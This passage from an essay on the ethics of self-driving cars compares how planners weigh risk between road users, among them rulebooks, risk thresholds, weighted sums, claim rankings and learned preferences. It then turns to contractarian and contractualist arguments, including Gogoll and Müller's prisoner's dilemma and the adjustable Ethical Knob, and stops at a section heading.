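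Andrea Censi and colleagues, then at the self-driving company nuTonomy, proposed a more flexible ranking in 2019, which they called a rulebook. Each rule comes with a measure of how badly a trajectory breaks it, such as the distance over a line or the speed of an impact, and engineers specify which rules outrank which. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it does better on some higher-priority rule. The engineers don't have to rank every pair of rules. For example, they can put protecting people above keeping to the lane but leave lane-keeping and comfort unranked, so they don't have to impose an order where nobody has settled the question. However, the planner may be left with several trajectories, none better than the others, and still have to choose one.

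Engineers can also approximate a ranking of values while still adding their costs together, by making some costs much larger than others. In *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles*, De Moura, Chatila and colleagues (2020) made the cost of breaking traffic law and the cost of coming too close to other road users differ by a factor of about ten, so that the car would not trade one against the other. This works only while the smaller cost stays small, since eleven units of it would outweigh one unit of the larger.

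### Measuring risk and setting a limit

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, combined a limit with a weighted sum. They wanted their planner to follow the recommendations of a European Commission expert group, which had called for "shared ethical principles" in managing risk. The planner uses five principles: a maximum acceptable risk, low total risk, equality, priority for the worst-off, and responsibility.

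For every trajectory, the planner assigns each road user a risk, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. To get the probability, a neural network predicts where each road user will be, with a bell curve around the most likely position, and the planner calculates the chance that the car will overlap with them. The harm depends mainly on how abruptly the collision would change a person's velocity. For road users A and B with masses *m* and speeds *v*, colliding at an angle α, the change for A is

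Δ*v*<sub>A</sub> = *m*<sub>B</sub> / (*m*<sub>A</sub> + *m*<sub>B</sub>) × √(*v*<sub>A</sub>² + *v*<sub>B</sub>² − 2*v*<sub>A</sub>*v*<sub>B</sub> cos α).

If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian who is standing still, the pedestrian's velocity changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. The planner then converts this change into a harm *H* between 0 and 1:

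*H* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*<sub>area</sub></sup>).

*H* is the probability of an injury of at least grade 3 on a medical scale that runs to 6. It follows an S-shaped curve that is low for gentle collisions, rises steeply for moderate ones and levels off near 1 for severe ones. The constants come from American crash records, with separate curves for people inside and outside vehicles, and *c*<sub>area</sub> depends on which part of a vehicle is hit. The model excludes property damage and personal characteristics such as age and gender.

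Geisslinger and colleagues say they did not want to decide in general whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. But their measure largely settles the question, because it counts a fatal injury and a serious injury that the victim survives in the same way. Kauppinen's five classes of injury would distinguish the two.

The risk to a person changes along a trajectory. The planner uses the highest value rather than the sum, because the chances of hitting the same person at two moments a tenth of a second apart are not independent.

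The planner next sorts the trajectories into four validity levels and considers only those in the highest level that isn't empty. One test of validity is whether a trajectory stays within the maximum acceptable risk, which the car may exceed only if it has no alternative. If any trajectories are valid, the planner adds together their costs for risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. If none are, it considers only risk.

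Geisslinger's doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), shows the effect of the limit in a simulation. A car comes up behind a slow scooter on a rural road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a limit, the car overtakes, because the penalty for driving below its target speed outweighs the extra risk. With a limit of one in ten million, it stays behind the scooter, although it has no rule about scooters or safe distances. This result depended on the planning horizon, because a car that planned one second ahead instead of two could not properly assess the risk of overtaking.

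A limit on risk rules out any risk above a certain level, however convenient, but allows risk and convenience to be traded below it. That seems closer to how people think about driving than strict priority for safety. However, it forbids a trajectory just over the limit while leaving one just under it open to trade-offs. A limit on each manoeuvre also does not restrict the number of manoeuvres. A car that took a one-in-ten-million risk every two seconds would accumulate a risk of nearly two in ten thousand per hour.

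In the running case, every trajectory gives somebody at least a 0.40 chance of death, which is far above any limit Geisslinger tested. The planner would therefore compare the three trajectories on risk alone, ignoring comfort and progress.

### The four terms

The risk cost is a weighted sum of four terms. The first is the average of everyone's risks, which Geisslinger and colleagues call the Bayes principle. It ranks trajectories the same way as total risk, but dividing by the number of people keeps the scale the same however many people are present. The equality term is the average difference in risk between pairs of people. The worst-off term is the greatest harm anyone might suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least one to scale it down. The responsibility term lowers the cost for risks to people who are responsible for the danger.

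Like the pluralists, Geisslinger argues from counterexamples, supporting the use of several terms by showing numerically how each of the first three can go wrong alone. Minimising total risk would give one person a 50 per cent chance of the greatest possible harm rather than give two people a 50 per cent chance each of a harm of 0.6. Equality alone would prefer certain, maximal harm for two people to a 10 per cent chance of slight harm for one of them. The worst-off term would make it certain that two people suffer harms of 0.6 and 0.5 rather than give each a 50 per cent chance of the greatest harm.

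For the responsibility term, the planner gives each road user a share of responsibility between 0 and 1. It works out which areas each person could legally and physically reach. If a collision could happen only outside someone's legal area, that person gets some of the responsibility. People in motor vehicles always get a small share because heavy, fast vehicles create most of the danger on the road. The planner then multiplies each person's risk by their share and subtracts the result from the total-risk term. The share must stay below 1 because a share of 1 would remove that person's risk from the total-risk term.

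The deduction has to be on the same scale as the average. In a group of four, each person's risk contributes a quarter of its value to the average. If the planner deducted the full share, anyone more than a quarter responsible would count negatively in these two terms, and the car would score better by endangering them. Geisslinger recognised this danger, and the formula in the dissertation divides the deduction by the number of people.

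### The weights in the running case

The published worst-off term cannot distinguish between the three trajectories in the running example, because somebody might die under each of them, so the table uses the highest individual risk instead. The table leaves out responsibility for now and gives each of the other three terms a weight of one.

| Trajectory | Average risk | Average gap | Highest individual risk | Sum with equal weights |
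|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRAKE | 0.2025 | 0.265 | **0.40** | 0.8675 |
| BARRIER | **0.125** | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.875 |
| CYCLE LANE | 0.1425 | **0.215** | 0.45 | **0.8075** |

The car swerves towards C, the lawful cyclist. CYCLE LANE comes first on one measure and second on the other two, and a weighted sum tends to favour options that do fairly well on everything. But if the weight on the worst-off rises above 2.2 while the others stay at one, the car brakes. If instead the weight on total risk rises above about 4.86, it steers into the barrier.

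Responsibility can also change the result. Suppose A and B each get a share of 0.5 for crossing against the signal, and P and C get none. The sum for BRAKE falls to 0.7675 and the sum for CYCLE LANE only to 0.795, so the car brakes. It does so whenever A and B's shares are above about 0.34. C is then safe, but only because the planner discounts the risk to A and B. If A and B had been crossing on a faulty walk signal, their shares would be zero and the car would hit C. The formula has no term for the fact that C was riding lawfully and was in no danger before the car swerved. Hübner and White's constraint would protect C on those grounds.

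The equality term can also lead the planner to put someone at greater risk without making anyone safer. Imagine a version of CYCLE LANE in which P's chance of death is 0.05 instead of 0.02 and nobody else's changes. The average risk rises by 0.0075, but the average gap falls by 0.015 because P is now closer to the others. The sum falls from 0.8075 to 0.80, so the planner would choose the worse version. In a group of four, the planner can choose to endanger the safest person in this way when the weight on equality is more than half the weight on total risk. Egalitarians can avoid this result by keeping the weight on equality low or by first discarding any trajectory that is worse for somebody and better for nobody.

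### Results in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from the United States, Europe and China, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard planner that did not consider risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, risk to the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, was much lower under the ethical one. However, harm to others in the simulated crashes was similar under both planners. The researchers attribute this mismatch between risk and harm to unavoidable inaccuracy in the risk model and the small number of crashes.

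This test used equal weights only as an example. It also left out responsibility, because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car. A simulated driver behind the car would not brake if it slowed down, so some crashes happened that a real driver would have avoided.

The dissertation repeats the test with weights from an online survey (0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off). It also tests each term alone. The figures in the table are total harm over all the simulated crashes, or roughly the expected number of serious injuries.

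| Planner | Harm in the car | Harm outside the car | Part suffered by pedestrians, cyclists and similar | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | **14.90** |
| Equality only | 14.74 | **5.50** | **0.89** | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Selfish | **8.97** | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

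Compared with the selfish planner, the survey weights cut harm to pedestrians and cyclists by more than half and raised harm inside the car by about 6 per cent. But minimising total risk alone had almost the same effect. It led to less harm than the survey weights for people in the car and for people outside it as a whole, and only slightly more for pedestrians and cyclists. These figures support considering other people's risk but give little support to weighing several values. The worst-off term did badly even for pedestrians and cyclists, presumably because it ignores probability and so allows likely injuries in order to avoid unlikely disasters.

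The limit on acceptable risk made more difference to total harm than the choice between selfish and ethical weights. With the survey weights, a limit of one in 100,000 reduced the total from 15.21 to 12.00. A stricter limit of one in a million raised it to 12.73, probably because slowing down is dangerous when other traffic does not react. Figures from such an artificial world may still be useful for comparing planners, but they are not forecasts for real streets.

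Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, reused the terms for total risk, equality and the worst-off in a system that learns to drive by trial and error. The system earns a reward for speed, progress and arriving safely. The three terms make up a separate risk score, and training looks for the highest reward that keeps this score under a limit. During training, the software gives the risk score a weight relative to the reward and raises that weight whenever the score exceeds the limit. Engineers therefore choose the limit and let training find the weight that satisfies it, instead of choosing the weight directly as they would in a weighted sum.

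After training on 1,300 recorded scenarios, the researchers tested the system on 75 new ones. With the strictest limit, 0.6, the average risk to others was 0.071 for the ethical version, 0.099 for a selfish version and 0.398 for a standard version with no risk cost. The car's own risk was 0.029, 0.041 and 0.082 respectively. The ethical version was safer for its own occupants than the selfish one, perhaps because avoiding conflicts protects everyone. But the results varied widely between scenarios, and with a limit of 1.0 the selfish version had the lower risk for itself, 0.025 against 0.031. All these figures are risks calculated with the formula used in training, not counts of crashes.

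The limit seems to have mattered at least as much as the ethics. When Li and Okhrin put the three terms into the reward as a penalty with no limit, the risk to others was 0.158, higher than for the selfish version with the strictest limit.

### Ranking people's claims

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, rank people's claims instead of values. In their Ethical Valence Theory, every road user has a claim on how the car behaves, and the claim is stronger the worse the person's injuries would be. Each claim is a pro tanto reason, which means other reasons can outweigh it. Each person also has a valence, a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find it to protect them. In one example, pedestrians under 18 come first, followed by pedestrians over 65, young passengers, old passengers, other adult pedestrians and other adult passengers.

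A "moral profile" then determines how the car balances risks to its passengers against risks to people outside. Under risk-averse altruism, the car protects the person with the highest rank as long as the risk to its passengers is not severe. Under threshold egoism, it protects its passengers as long as the risk to someone of higher rank is not severe. A risk is severe if, just before the collision, the difference in velocity between the car and whatever it hits is more than 6.94 metres per second for a pedestrian or 7.78 metres per second for a frontal crash.

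Evans and colleagues work through a case in which a car carrying a child and two adults can hit an oncoming car, a young pedestrian or a wall. At 15 metres per second, all three collisions are severe. The altruistic car protects its passengers by hitting the pedestrian, and the egoistic car hits the wall. At half that speed, hitting the pedestrian or the wall is no longer severe, so the two cars swap choices. The altruistic car therefore spares the pedestrian at the lower speed but hits them at the higher one, when the collision would do them more harm. This is hard to defend as altruism, although it follows from the promise not to sacrifice the passengers.

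The theory is explicitly pluralist, since it counts both good results and special obligations, such as the one a car may have to its passengers. It also takes from contractualism a ban on aggregation (adding up the gains or losses of different people). But when groups are involved, the group with more high-ranking members takes precedence, so numbers do count within a rank.

Ranking by age would also conflict with the guidelines of a German government ethics commission, which forbid distinctions based on personal features. That leaves categories such as pedestrian and cyclist. Suppose that in the running case "severe" means more than a 0.10 chance of death. An altruistic car would rule out BARRIER, where P's risk is 0.50. It would then swerve towards C if pedestrians rank highest and brake if cyclists do, though most people have probably never thought of ranking the two.

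In *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023), the ranks become numerical weights that also apply in ordinary driving, so the car keeps a greater distance from people with stronger claims. Evans, de Moura and colleagues insist that the car itself does no moral reasoning. Human experts choose the ranks and profiles, and the software only calculates.

### Learning from people's verdicts

People are often surer about particular cases than about how much weight each value deserves, so software could work out the weighing from cases. GenEth, a program by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, does this with the verdicts of ethicists. *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle* (Narayanan, 2019) describes using the method to decide when a car should take control from a human driver. A person lists the ethically relevant features, the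 duties to satisfy and the possible actions, then supplies cases with the preferable action marked. The program searches for a general logical rule that fits the cases. It might learn, for example, that preventing a collision outweighs respect for the driver's control, but that keeping the car in the middle of its lane does not.

Ross would have approved of starting from convictions about cases, and people can read the resulting rule and argue with it. Narayanan objects that the features are all yes-or-no, whereas the importance of leaving the driver in control may vary continuously with what the sensors detect. Missing data would also cause problems, and the program could learn the prejudices of whoever supplied the cases. Narayanan's alternative treats risk as a matter of degree, so speed is wholly low-risk up to 40 miles per hour, wholly high-risk from 80, and partly both in between. The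 system learns rules from its own simulations, to keep out human bias. But Narayanan drew the risk curves by hand for the demonstration, so the rules still reflect one person's choices.

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) trains a driving policy on human preferences, a method now common for language models. The team wrote 200 scenarios in which a car can no longer avoid a collision by braking and must stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Two college raters with no training in ethics compared pairs of outcomes and marked the more ethical one. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the driving policy learned to score well on the reward model.

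When trained with the raters' feedback, the policy chose the action with the fewest casualties in 42.5 per cent of the test scenarios. When trained directly on a reward for safe outcomes instead, it did so in 90.3 per cent. The researchers conclude that the raters favoured self-sacrifice over saving the most people and that the policy learned this preference from them.

The raters never agreed to minimise casualties, so the 42.5 per cent does not measure how far the policy failed to learn their moral views. It is still unclear whether the policy learned those views. It never swerved left, although doing so would have minimised casualties in half the scenarios, and it often swerved right. A preference for heroism or for inaction would not obviously explain favouring right over left. Mbrice and colleagues say that the reward model overfitted to noise in the raters' preferences, and they acknowledge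 that two raters cannot represent people in general.

Learning from verdicts works only if the verdicts reflect a consistent way of weighing values and there are enough of them to find it. If the result looks wrong, nobody can tell from the network whether the raters valued something unexpected or the training went badly. GenEth's rules are easier to check, but somebody still has to decide which features of a case the program may consider.

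### Whether a single score is compatible with pluralism

Pluralists might object to a weighted sum whatever the weights are. If fairness and safety are different values, a total of 0.8075 does not seem to be an amount of anything. An engineer who puts both on one scale appears to have assumed that they are the same kind of thing.

Philosophers call two values incommensurable if no common unit measures both. Such values can still be combined in a weighted sum. Someone who gives up some pay to live near their parents does not have to think that time with parents is a kind of money. Similarly, equal weights in the running case mean that raising the highest individual risk by 0.01 is as bad as raising total risk by 0.04. The weights record how much of an increase in one risk the engineer would accept to reduce the other. They need not imply that both concerns are forms of some deeper value. Someone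 who ranked the values or set limits would also be deciding what to give up for what, though less openly.

Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz, go further and hold that options can be incomparable, which means that neither is better and they are not equally good. They test for this by slightly improving one option. Suppose somebody thinks that neither BRAKE nor BARRIER is better. If the two were equally good, lowering P's chance of death at the barrier from 0.50 to 0.49 would make BARRIER better. Many people would still be unable to choose, which suggests that the options were not equal. A weighted sum cannot represent incomparability, because two totals are either equal or one is lower.

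AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) describes a design that allows for incomparable values. Manufacturers already specify an operational design domain, the road, weather and speed conditions in which a car may drive itself. A value-aligned domain would also specify which values take priority in which conditions. Safety might always come before comfort, while punctuality might come before saving energy on the way to a meeting but not on a leisure trip. Where neither value has priority, the car could refer the decision to the passenger or the company that runs the fleet. This is sensible for punctuality and energy, but nobody can answer in the half-second before a crash, so engineers would still need to set a default. If the options really are incomparable, several defaults might be equally defensible.

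A weighted sum also assumes that each value matters to the same degree in every situation, which is harder for a follower of Ross to accept. A large gap between A's risk and C's seems unfair if A did nothing wrong, but less so if A ran into the road without looking. In Geisslinger and colleagues' formula, responsibility reduces how much A's risk counts towards the total, but the gap between A and C counts in full either way. Engineers could fix this by making the weight on equality depend on responsibility. Adding more such exceptions would bring the formula closer to Ross's judgement, but would also make it harder to understand or check.

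The sum also doesn't show which duties were outweighed, although on Ross's view an outweighed duty may still call for an apology. Software can easily fix this by recording how much each term contributed to a decision. If the car braked and killed A, the operator could then at least tell A's family which considerations had counted in A's favour and what had outweighed them.

### Who may set the weights

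If nobody else decides, the manufacturer's engineers will set the weights. Geisslinger and colleagues refuse to recommend any. They write that the weights should come from a consensus among all road users, and that different countries or even individuals might want different ones.

The dissertation's survey was a first attempt to find out what people want. Each of its nine questions showed two people and two options, with a chance and a severity of harm for each person, and asked which option was better. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights, and nine answers narrow them down considerably. After Geisslinger removed people who had clicked through too fast, 247 respondents were left. On average, they gave 53.5 per cent of the weight to total risk, 34.7 per cent to the worst-off and 11.7 per cent to equality. For 80.6 per cent of respondents, some combination of weights fitted all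 nine answers, whereas random answers would fit about 7 per cent of the time.

This is fairly good evidence that a weighted sum can describe how people choose in simple cases. But no question involved more than two people, so the answers could not show whether people would let many small risks outweigh one large one. The questions also left out who had caused the danger and who had been safe before it. The participants were mostly German, and about 80 per cent were men.

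Their weights on the worst-off also varied by about 85 percentage points, so few of them may hold the average view. Averaging can even select an option that is nobody's first choice. Suppose half the public cares only about total risk and half only about the worst-off. In the running case, the first half wants BARRIER and the second half wants BRAKE. If the regulator averages their weights, CYCLE LANE has the lowest score, at 0.296 against 0.301 for BRAKE and 0.3125 for BARRIER. Both halves rank CYCLE LANE second, so they might accept it as a compromise, but C would bear the risk.

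## What agreement is supposed to justify

C might ask why a compromise between two groups of voters should decide how much danger C is in. C didn't buy the car, had no say in its settings and doesn't benefit from the ride. A regulator could reply that the weights came from an honest survey, but that only explains where the rule came from. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, makes the same complaint about referendums. A majority for or against capital punishment does not settle whether it is right, and he thinks the same is true of choosing between lives on the road.

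Philosophers in the social contract tradition think that anyone who puts someone else at risk owes that person a justification they could accept. They appeal to agreement because it requires everyone's acceptance, including that of a person whose heavy loss could be hidden in a total of benefits and harms. According to Hübner and White, liberals widely accept that any mandatory rule for crashes must be one that no member of society could reasonably reject.

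Asking everybody would not work, because one stubborn person could block every rule and other people agree too easily. Suikkanen's *Contractualism* considers the simple view that an act is right if the people it affects accept the reasons for it. This view implies that it is right to treat some people badly because they are too modest to object. A cyclist who believed that roads are for cars might put up with CYCLE LANE, but that would not make it fair. Contract theorists therefore ask what people would agree to under certain conditions, and they disagree about the conditions.

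### Three tests of agreement

Contractarians hold that rules are justified if self-interested people would agree to them for mutual advantage. Thomas Hobbes gave the classic version in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that without a government, people have reason to fear one another, because even the weakest can kill the strongest, so everyone gains by submitting to a common authority. David Gauthier is the best-known modern contractarian. The parties to such a bargain know who they are, and they accept a rule only if it leaves them better off than no agreement would. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, they may want to justify themselves to others, but only to get cooperation. Héder recommends a contractarian approach to self-driving cars, and points out that people can adopt it for cars without adopting it for the rest of life.

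Contractualists start instead from the idea that people are equals who owe each other reasons. In Rawls's version, the parties choose rules from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which person they will be. They look after their own interests, but since they could be anyone, they have to consider everyone's. Rawls meant this as a test for the basic institutions of a society rather than for individual acts.

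Scanlon's parties know who they are. They consider other people because they want to be able to justify themselves to those people, and they want this for its own sake. A principle fails Scanlon's test if someone has a stronger objection to it than anyone has to some alternative.

In the running case, a contractarian would ask what P and C could each gain from having a common rule. Rawls would ask which rule someone would choose if they might turn out to be P, A, B or C, and Scanlon would compare the objections that each of the four could raise. Only the contractarian's answer depends on how C could help or harm P. *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* (Nyholm, 2018) calls all three approaches "contractualist", as do many writers on self-driving cars. But the difference matters a lot to people who have nothing to bargain with.

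### The bargain between car owners

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller published the best-known contractarian argument about self-driving cars in 2017. They compared a personal ethics setting, which each owner chooses, with a mandatory one, which is the same for every car. For simplicity, they assumed that a car either protects its occupants above all else or minimises harm to everyone.

Suppose two owners, D and E, are each travelling alone when their cars meet in an emergency. Luck determines which car has room to act. That car can expose its own passenger to a 0.10 chance of death or the other car's passenger to a 0.50 chance. These numbers are invented. The table gives D's risk and then E's, before anyone knows which car will have room to act.

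| | E's car minimises harm | E's car protects E |
|---|---|---|
| **D's car minimises harm** | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.30, 0 |
| **D's car protects D** | 0, 0.30 | 0.25, 0.25 |

A car that protects D lowers D's chance of death by 0.05, whatever E does. The same is true for E. If both choose cars that protect themselves, each faces a 0.25 chance of death, compared with 0.05 if both cars minimised harm. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

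Even owners who would accept a risk to spare others eventually switch, because they don't want selfish owners to take advantage of them. A promise between D and E wouldn't help, since each would still gain by breaking it. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the government has to step in, most easily with an industry standard that binds manufacturers directly. Bracanović quotes the maxim they would put in that standard: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

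The prisoner's dilemma shows only that D and E would both gain from a binding rule. To show which rule, Gogoll and Müller argue that nobody can know what position they will occupy in a future accident, so everyone should treat every position as equally likely. Hübner and White compare this with an argument by the economist John Harsanyi. If there are *N* positions and the person in position *i* would have well-being *U*<sub>*i*</sub>, someone with an equal chance of each position can expect

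Σ (1/*N*) × *U*<sub>*i*</sub> = (Σ *U*<sub>*i*</sub>) / *N*,

which is the average. A self-interested person would therefore choose the rule with the highest average well-being or, for harms, the lowest average risk. Someone with an equal chance of being P, A, B or C would choose BARRIER, which has the lowest average. The argument arrives at the rule that a utilitarian would choose without assuming that anybody cares about total harm.

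### What buyers want

The argument depends on there being buyers who prefer cars that protect them. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, found that this preference was common in online surveys of Americans, even among people who thought it more moral for a car to minimise deaths. When participants in one survey imagined riding with a relative, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them.

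The same surveys pose a problem for Gogoll and Müller's conclusion. Most participants did not want the law to enforce such sacrifices, and the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without regulation and 21 with it. Gogoll and Müller could answer that people often fail to see what is in their interest. Participants imagined themselves in the car whose occupants might be sacrificed, so they may not have thought about the times when somebody else's car would spare them.

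However, the table also leaves out the option of not buying a self-driving car. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that if a harm-minimising rule put people off, the extra deaths from human driving could outnumber the lives the rule saved. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* reports a similar pattern in Britain and Japan, where every mandatory setting attracted fewer would-be buyers than a car with no setting specified. It suggests that letting people choose might save the most lives, at least at first. Given Waymo's safety record, delaying the adoption of self-driving cars could easily matter more than how they behave in rare dilemmas.

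People may also be less selfish than the argument assumes. Most of the Japanese respondents preferred cars that put pedestrians first, and Krügel found in a representative German survey that people would take some risk themselves to benefit other road users. The German questions were about degrees of risk in ordinary traffic, whereas the American ones were about certain death, which may explain much of the difference. If most owners only want assurance that others will do their share, a mandatory rule could still reassure them, but they would be less tempted to cheat than in the table.

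All these surveys asked about hypothetical purchases. Robotaxi passengers don't buy a car or choose its setting, so they can't push one another towards selfish settings in the way Gogoll and Müller describe. The company chooses for the whole fleet, and when two of its cars might collide, it has a reason to protect the passengers in both. It has less reason to protect a pedestrian at a customer's expense, though the risk of bad publicity may give it one. Nyholm recalls that in 2016 a Mercedes representative, Christoph von Hugo, said the company's self-driving cars would always put their occupants first. He took it back after an outcry.

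### Who gains from the bargain

D and E both gain because they are in exactly the same position, but real road users are not. Pan's *Autonomous cars* (2022) summarises an example by Gogoll and Müller in which one car carries one person, another carries two, and everyone in one of the cars will die. If both cars protect their own occupants and each is equally likely to succeed, an average of 1.5 people die. If both minimise harm, the person travelling alone always dies and the other two survive. Somebody with an equal chance of being any of the three has a one-in-two chance of dying if cars protect their own occupants and a one-in-three chance if minimising harm is mandatory.

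The result changes if D and E own the cars and the third person is a guest who rides with each of them equally often. Under the mandatory rule, D dies whenever the guest is with E, which is half the time. With selfish cars, D also dies half the time. E's chances are the same. Only the guest benefits from the rule, because their chance of death falls from one-half to zero. D and E may well want the rule if the guest is a friend or a child, but they have no selfish reason to agree to it. An owner who always travelled alone, on roads where most other cars carried two people, would be safer if all cars were selfish. Gogoll and Müller consider whether people would share cars to be safer, or even pay others to ride with them, which they think very unlikely.

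Pedestrians raise a more serious problem. Suppose that F never uses a car, and that in an emergency D's car can either accept a 0.10 chance of death for D or put a 0.50 chance on F. If the car minimises harm, F gains a great deal and D loses, and F never has a car that could protect D in return. Self-interested owners would do best with a rule that made their cars spare one another and put their passengers ahead of everyone else. Drivers have very little to fear from pedestrians, so the mutual fear that Hobbes could assume is largely missing here.

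Most drivers also walk, which gives them some reason to include pedestrians in the agreement. With these numbers, D would gain from including them if D were the one on foot in more than a sixth of such emergencies. But people who are driven everywhere would still prefer to leave pedestrians out, and children, who can't vote or buy cars, would have to rely on their parents' concern for them. Gauthier would not let D start the bargain from an advantage gained by making F worse off, so D couldn't demand something in return for not running F over. F would be safer because of this limit on bargaining, not because of anything F could offer.

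Gogoll and Müller avoid this result by treating every position as equally likely. In a footnote, they leave open whether "all people affected" includes pedestrians. Hübner and White reply that the argument has no principled way to leave bystanders out, since anyone might be one. They see this as a defect because it would allow a car to hit people in a roadside café whenever doing so would lower the total. But the argument counts F's safety only because it includes bystanders.

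However, the positions aren't equally likely. F knows that F will never be the passenger, and C knows who cycles to work every day. Harsanyi could ignore this because he meant equal chances as a moral requirement that makes people choose impartially. Gogoll and Müller present equal chances as a fact about what people know, which is false for many of the people whom cars put most at risk. The assumption is reasonable as a moral requirement, but it turns the argument from a bargain between self-interested people into a contractualist argument, which has to defend its idea of fairness.

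### Letting the passenger choose

In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) propose leaving the choice to the passenger. Their knob has an altruistic setting that puts other people first, an impartial setting that usually minimises deaths, and an egoistic setting that puts passengers first. Passengers could change the setting from trip to trip, for instance when they had a child with them. If the passenger's life was not at stake, the knob would have no effect and the car would minimise deaths.

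Contissa and colleagues' main argument is legal. Many legal systems excuse a driver who kills someone when that is the only way to survive. A programmer is in no such danger and may not have that excuse, so a manufacturer that programmed every car to save its passenger might be committing a crime. If the passenger sets the knob, the choice is made by the person whose life is at risk. Contissa and colleagues also think people would be more willing to use cars that reflected their own moral convictions.

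When outcomes are uncertain, the knob can be set to any value *x* between 0 and 1. The passenger's life gets weight *x*, and anyone else's gets 1 − *x*. If *x* is 0.6, the passenger counts one and a half times as much as a stranger. The car multiplies each person's weight by their chance of death and picks the option with the lower score. If swerving gives the passenger a 0.5 chance of death and going straight gives a pedestrian a 0.9 chance, swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and going straight scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of death is only 0.7, going straight scores 0.28 and the car doesn't swerve, although an impartial car would.

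The formula extends naturally to the running case if the risks to everyone outside the car are added together (under CYCLE LANE, 0.05 each for A and B and 0.45 for C, which makes 0.55):

- BRAKE: 0.01*x* + 0.80(1 − *x*)
- BARRIER: 0.50*x*
- CYCLE LANE: 0.02*x* + 0.55(1 − *x*)

With the knob at 0.50, the car steers into the barrier. At 0.54, it swerves towards C, and it continues to do so until the knob passes about 0.96, where P counts roughly 25 times as much as anyone else. Beyond that point it brakes, because braking is safest for P. A passenger who moved the knob very slightly towards self-interest would send the car at a cyclist, probably without realising it.

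Contissa and colleagues accept that the law would have to limit selfishness. At a setting of 0.95, a car would go straight on and certainly kill a pedestrian rather than give its passenger a 10 per cent chance of death. They leave each legal system to set the limit, and suggest that selfish passengers should pay higher insurance premiums. High enough premiums might keep D and E out of the prisoner's dilemma, since they would have to pay to protect themselves. But a rich passenger could still pay the premiums, and the insurance would compensate C's family only after C's death.

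Other critics worry about which settings people would choose. According to Nyholm, the philosopher Patrick Lin called adjustable settings a "terrible idea" because some owners might choose racist ones. A knob with a single scale rules that out, but it still gives the passenger authority over people who never agreed to it. Nyholm suggests a compromise that would let people choose to be more altruistic than the rules require, within limits that apply to every car. This seems right, because passengers who choose a more altruistic setting mostly put themselves at risk, apart from anyone riding with them. Their choice largely justifies that risk, but it does nothing to justify a selfish setting to C.

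Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, argues that the law must settle these dilemmas, rather than companies or individuals. But a law also needs a justification, and most of the people it puts at risk will never have agreed to it.

### Whether a hypothetical agreement binds anyone

If C had signed an agreement, C would at least have given their word, but contract theorists usually say only that C would have agreed, or would have had reason to. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one. Suppose someone would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, then found out on Tuesday that it was valuable. Nobody can make them sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that they would have agreed on Monday. As the car heads for the barrier, P might similarly object that they never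 chose that rule, even if they might have chosen it before knowing who would be in the car.

Bracanović makes a similar point about bystanders. He can presume that the person delivering his pizza agrees to help him get his dinner, because they both gain from the arrangement, but not that the same person agrees to be run over to stop Bracanović's car from hitting a truck. He concludes that cars should have no ethics settings, by which he means no rules for choosing one life over another.

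Contractarians can give up the claim that hypothetical agreement creates an obligation. For Gogoll and Müller, the imagined bargain shows only that a rule would be in everybody's interest, and an actual law then makes the rule binding. This is a reasonable approach, and software makes it easier, since a car can't abandon the rule at the last moment. But it gives no justification to people whose interests the rule doesn't serve. The fact that car owners would have agreed to a rule that favours them gives F no reason to accept it.

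Contractualists also deny that hypothetical agreement works like a promise. They imagine an agreement to find out whether there are reasons for the rule that each person, as an equal, ought to accept. Those reasons, rather than the agreement, justify the rule. Actual agreement would often be a worse test, because people may agree out of ignorance, fear or the excessive modesty that Suikkanen describes. On this view, Dworkin is right about contracts, but his objection does not apply to the way contractualists use agreement.

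This reply succeeds against the demand for actual consent, which no rule for cars could satisfy. If the car brakes, A and B each face a 0.40 chance of death that they didn't agree to. If it steers into the barrier, P may not have agreed to the risk. A car with no rule for choosing between lives would still do one of these things. Since somebody will be at risk without having consented, the best the operator can do is choose a rule supported by good reasons. But C would have less to complain about if C had agreed to the rule freely and knowing what it involved, and arguing that C ought to accept it doesn't have quite the same effect.

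### Whether the agreement does any work

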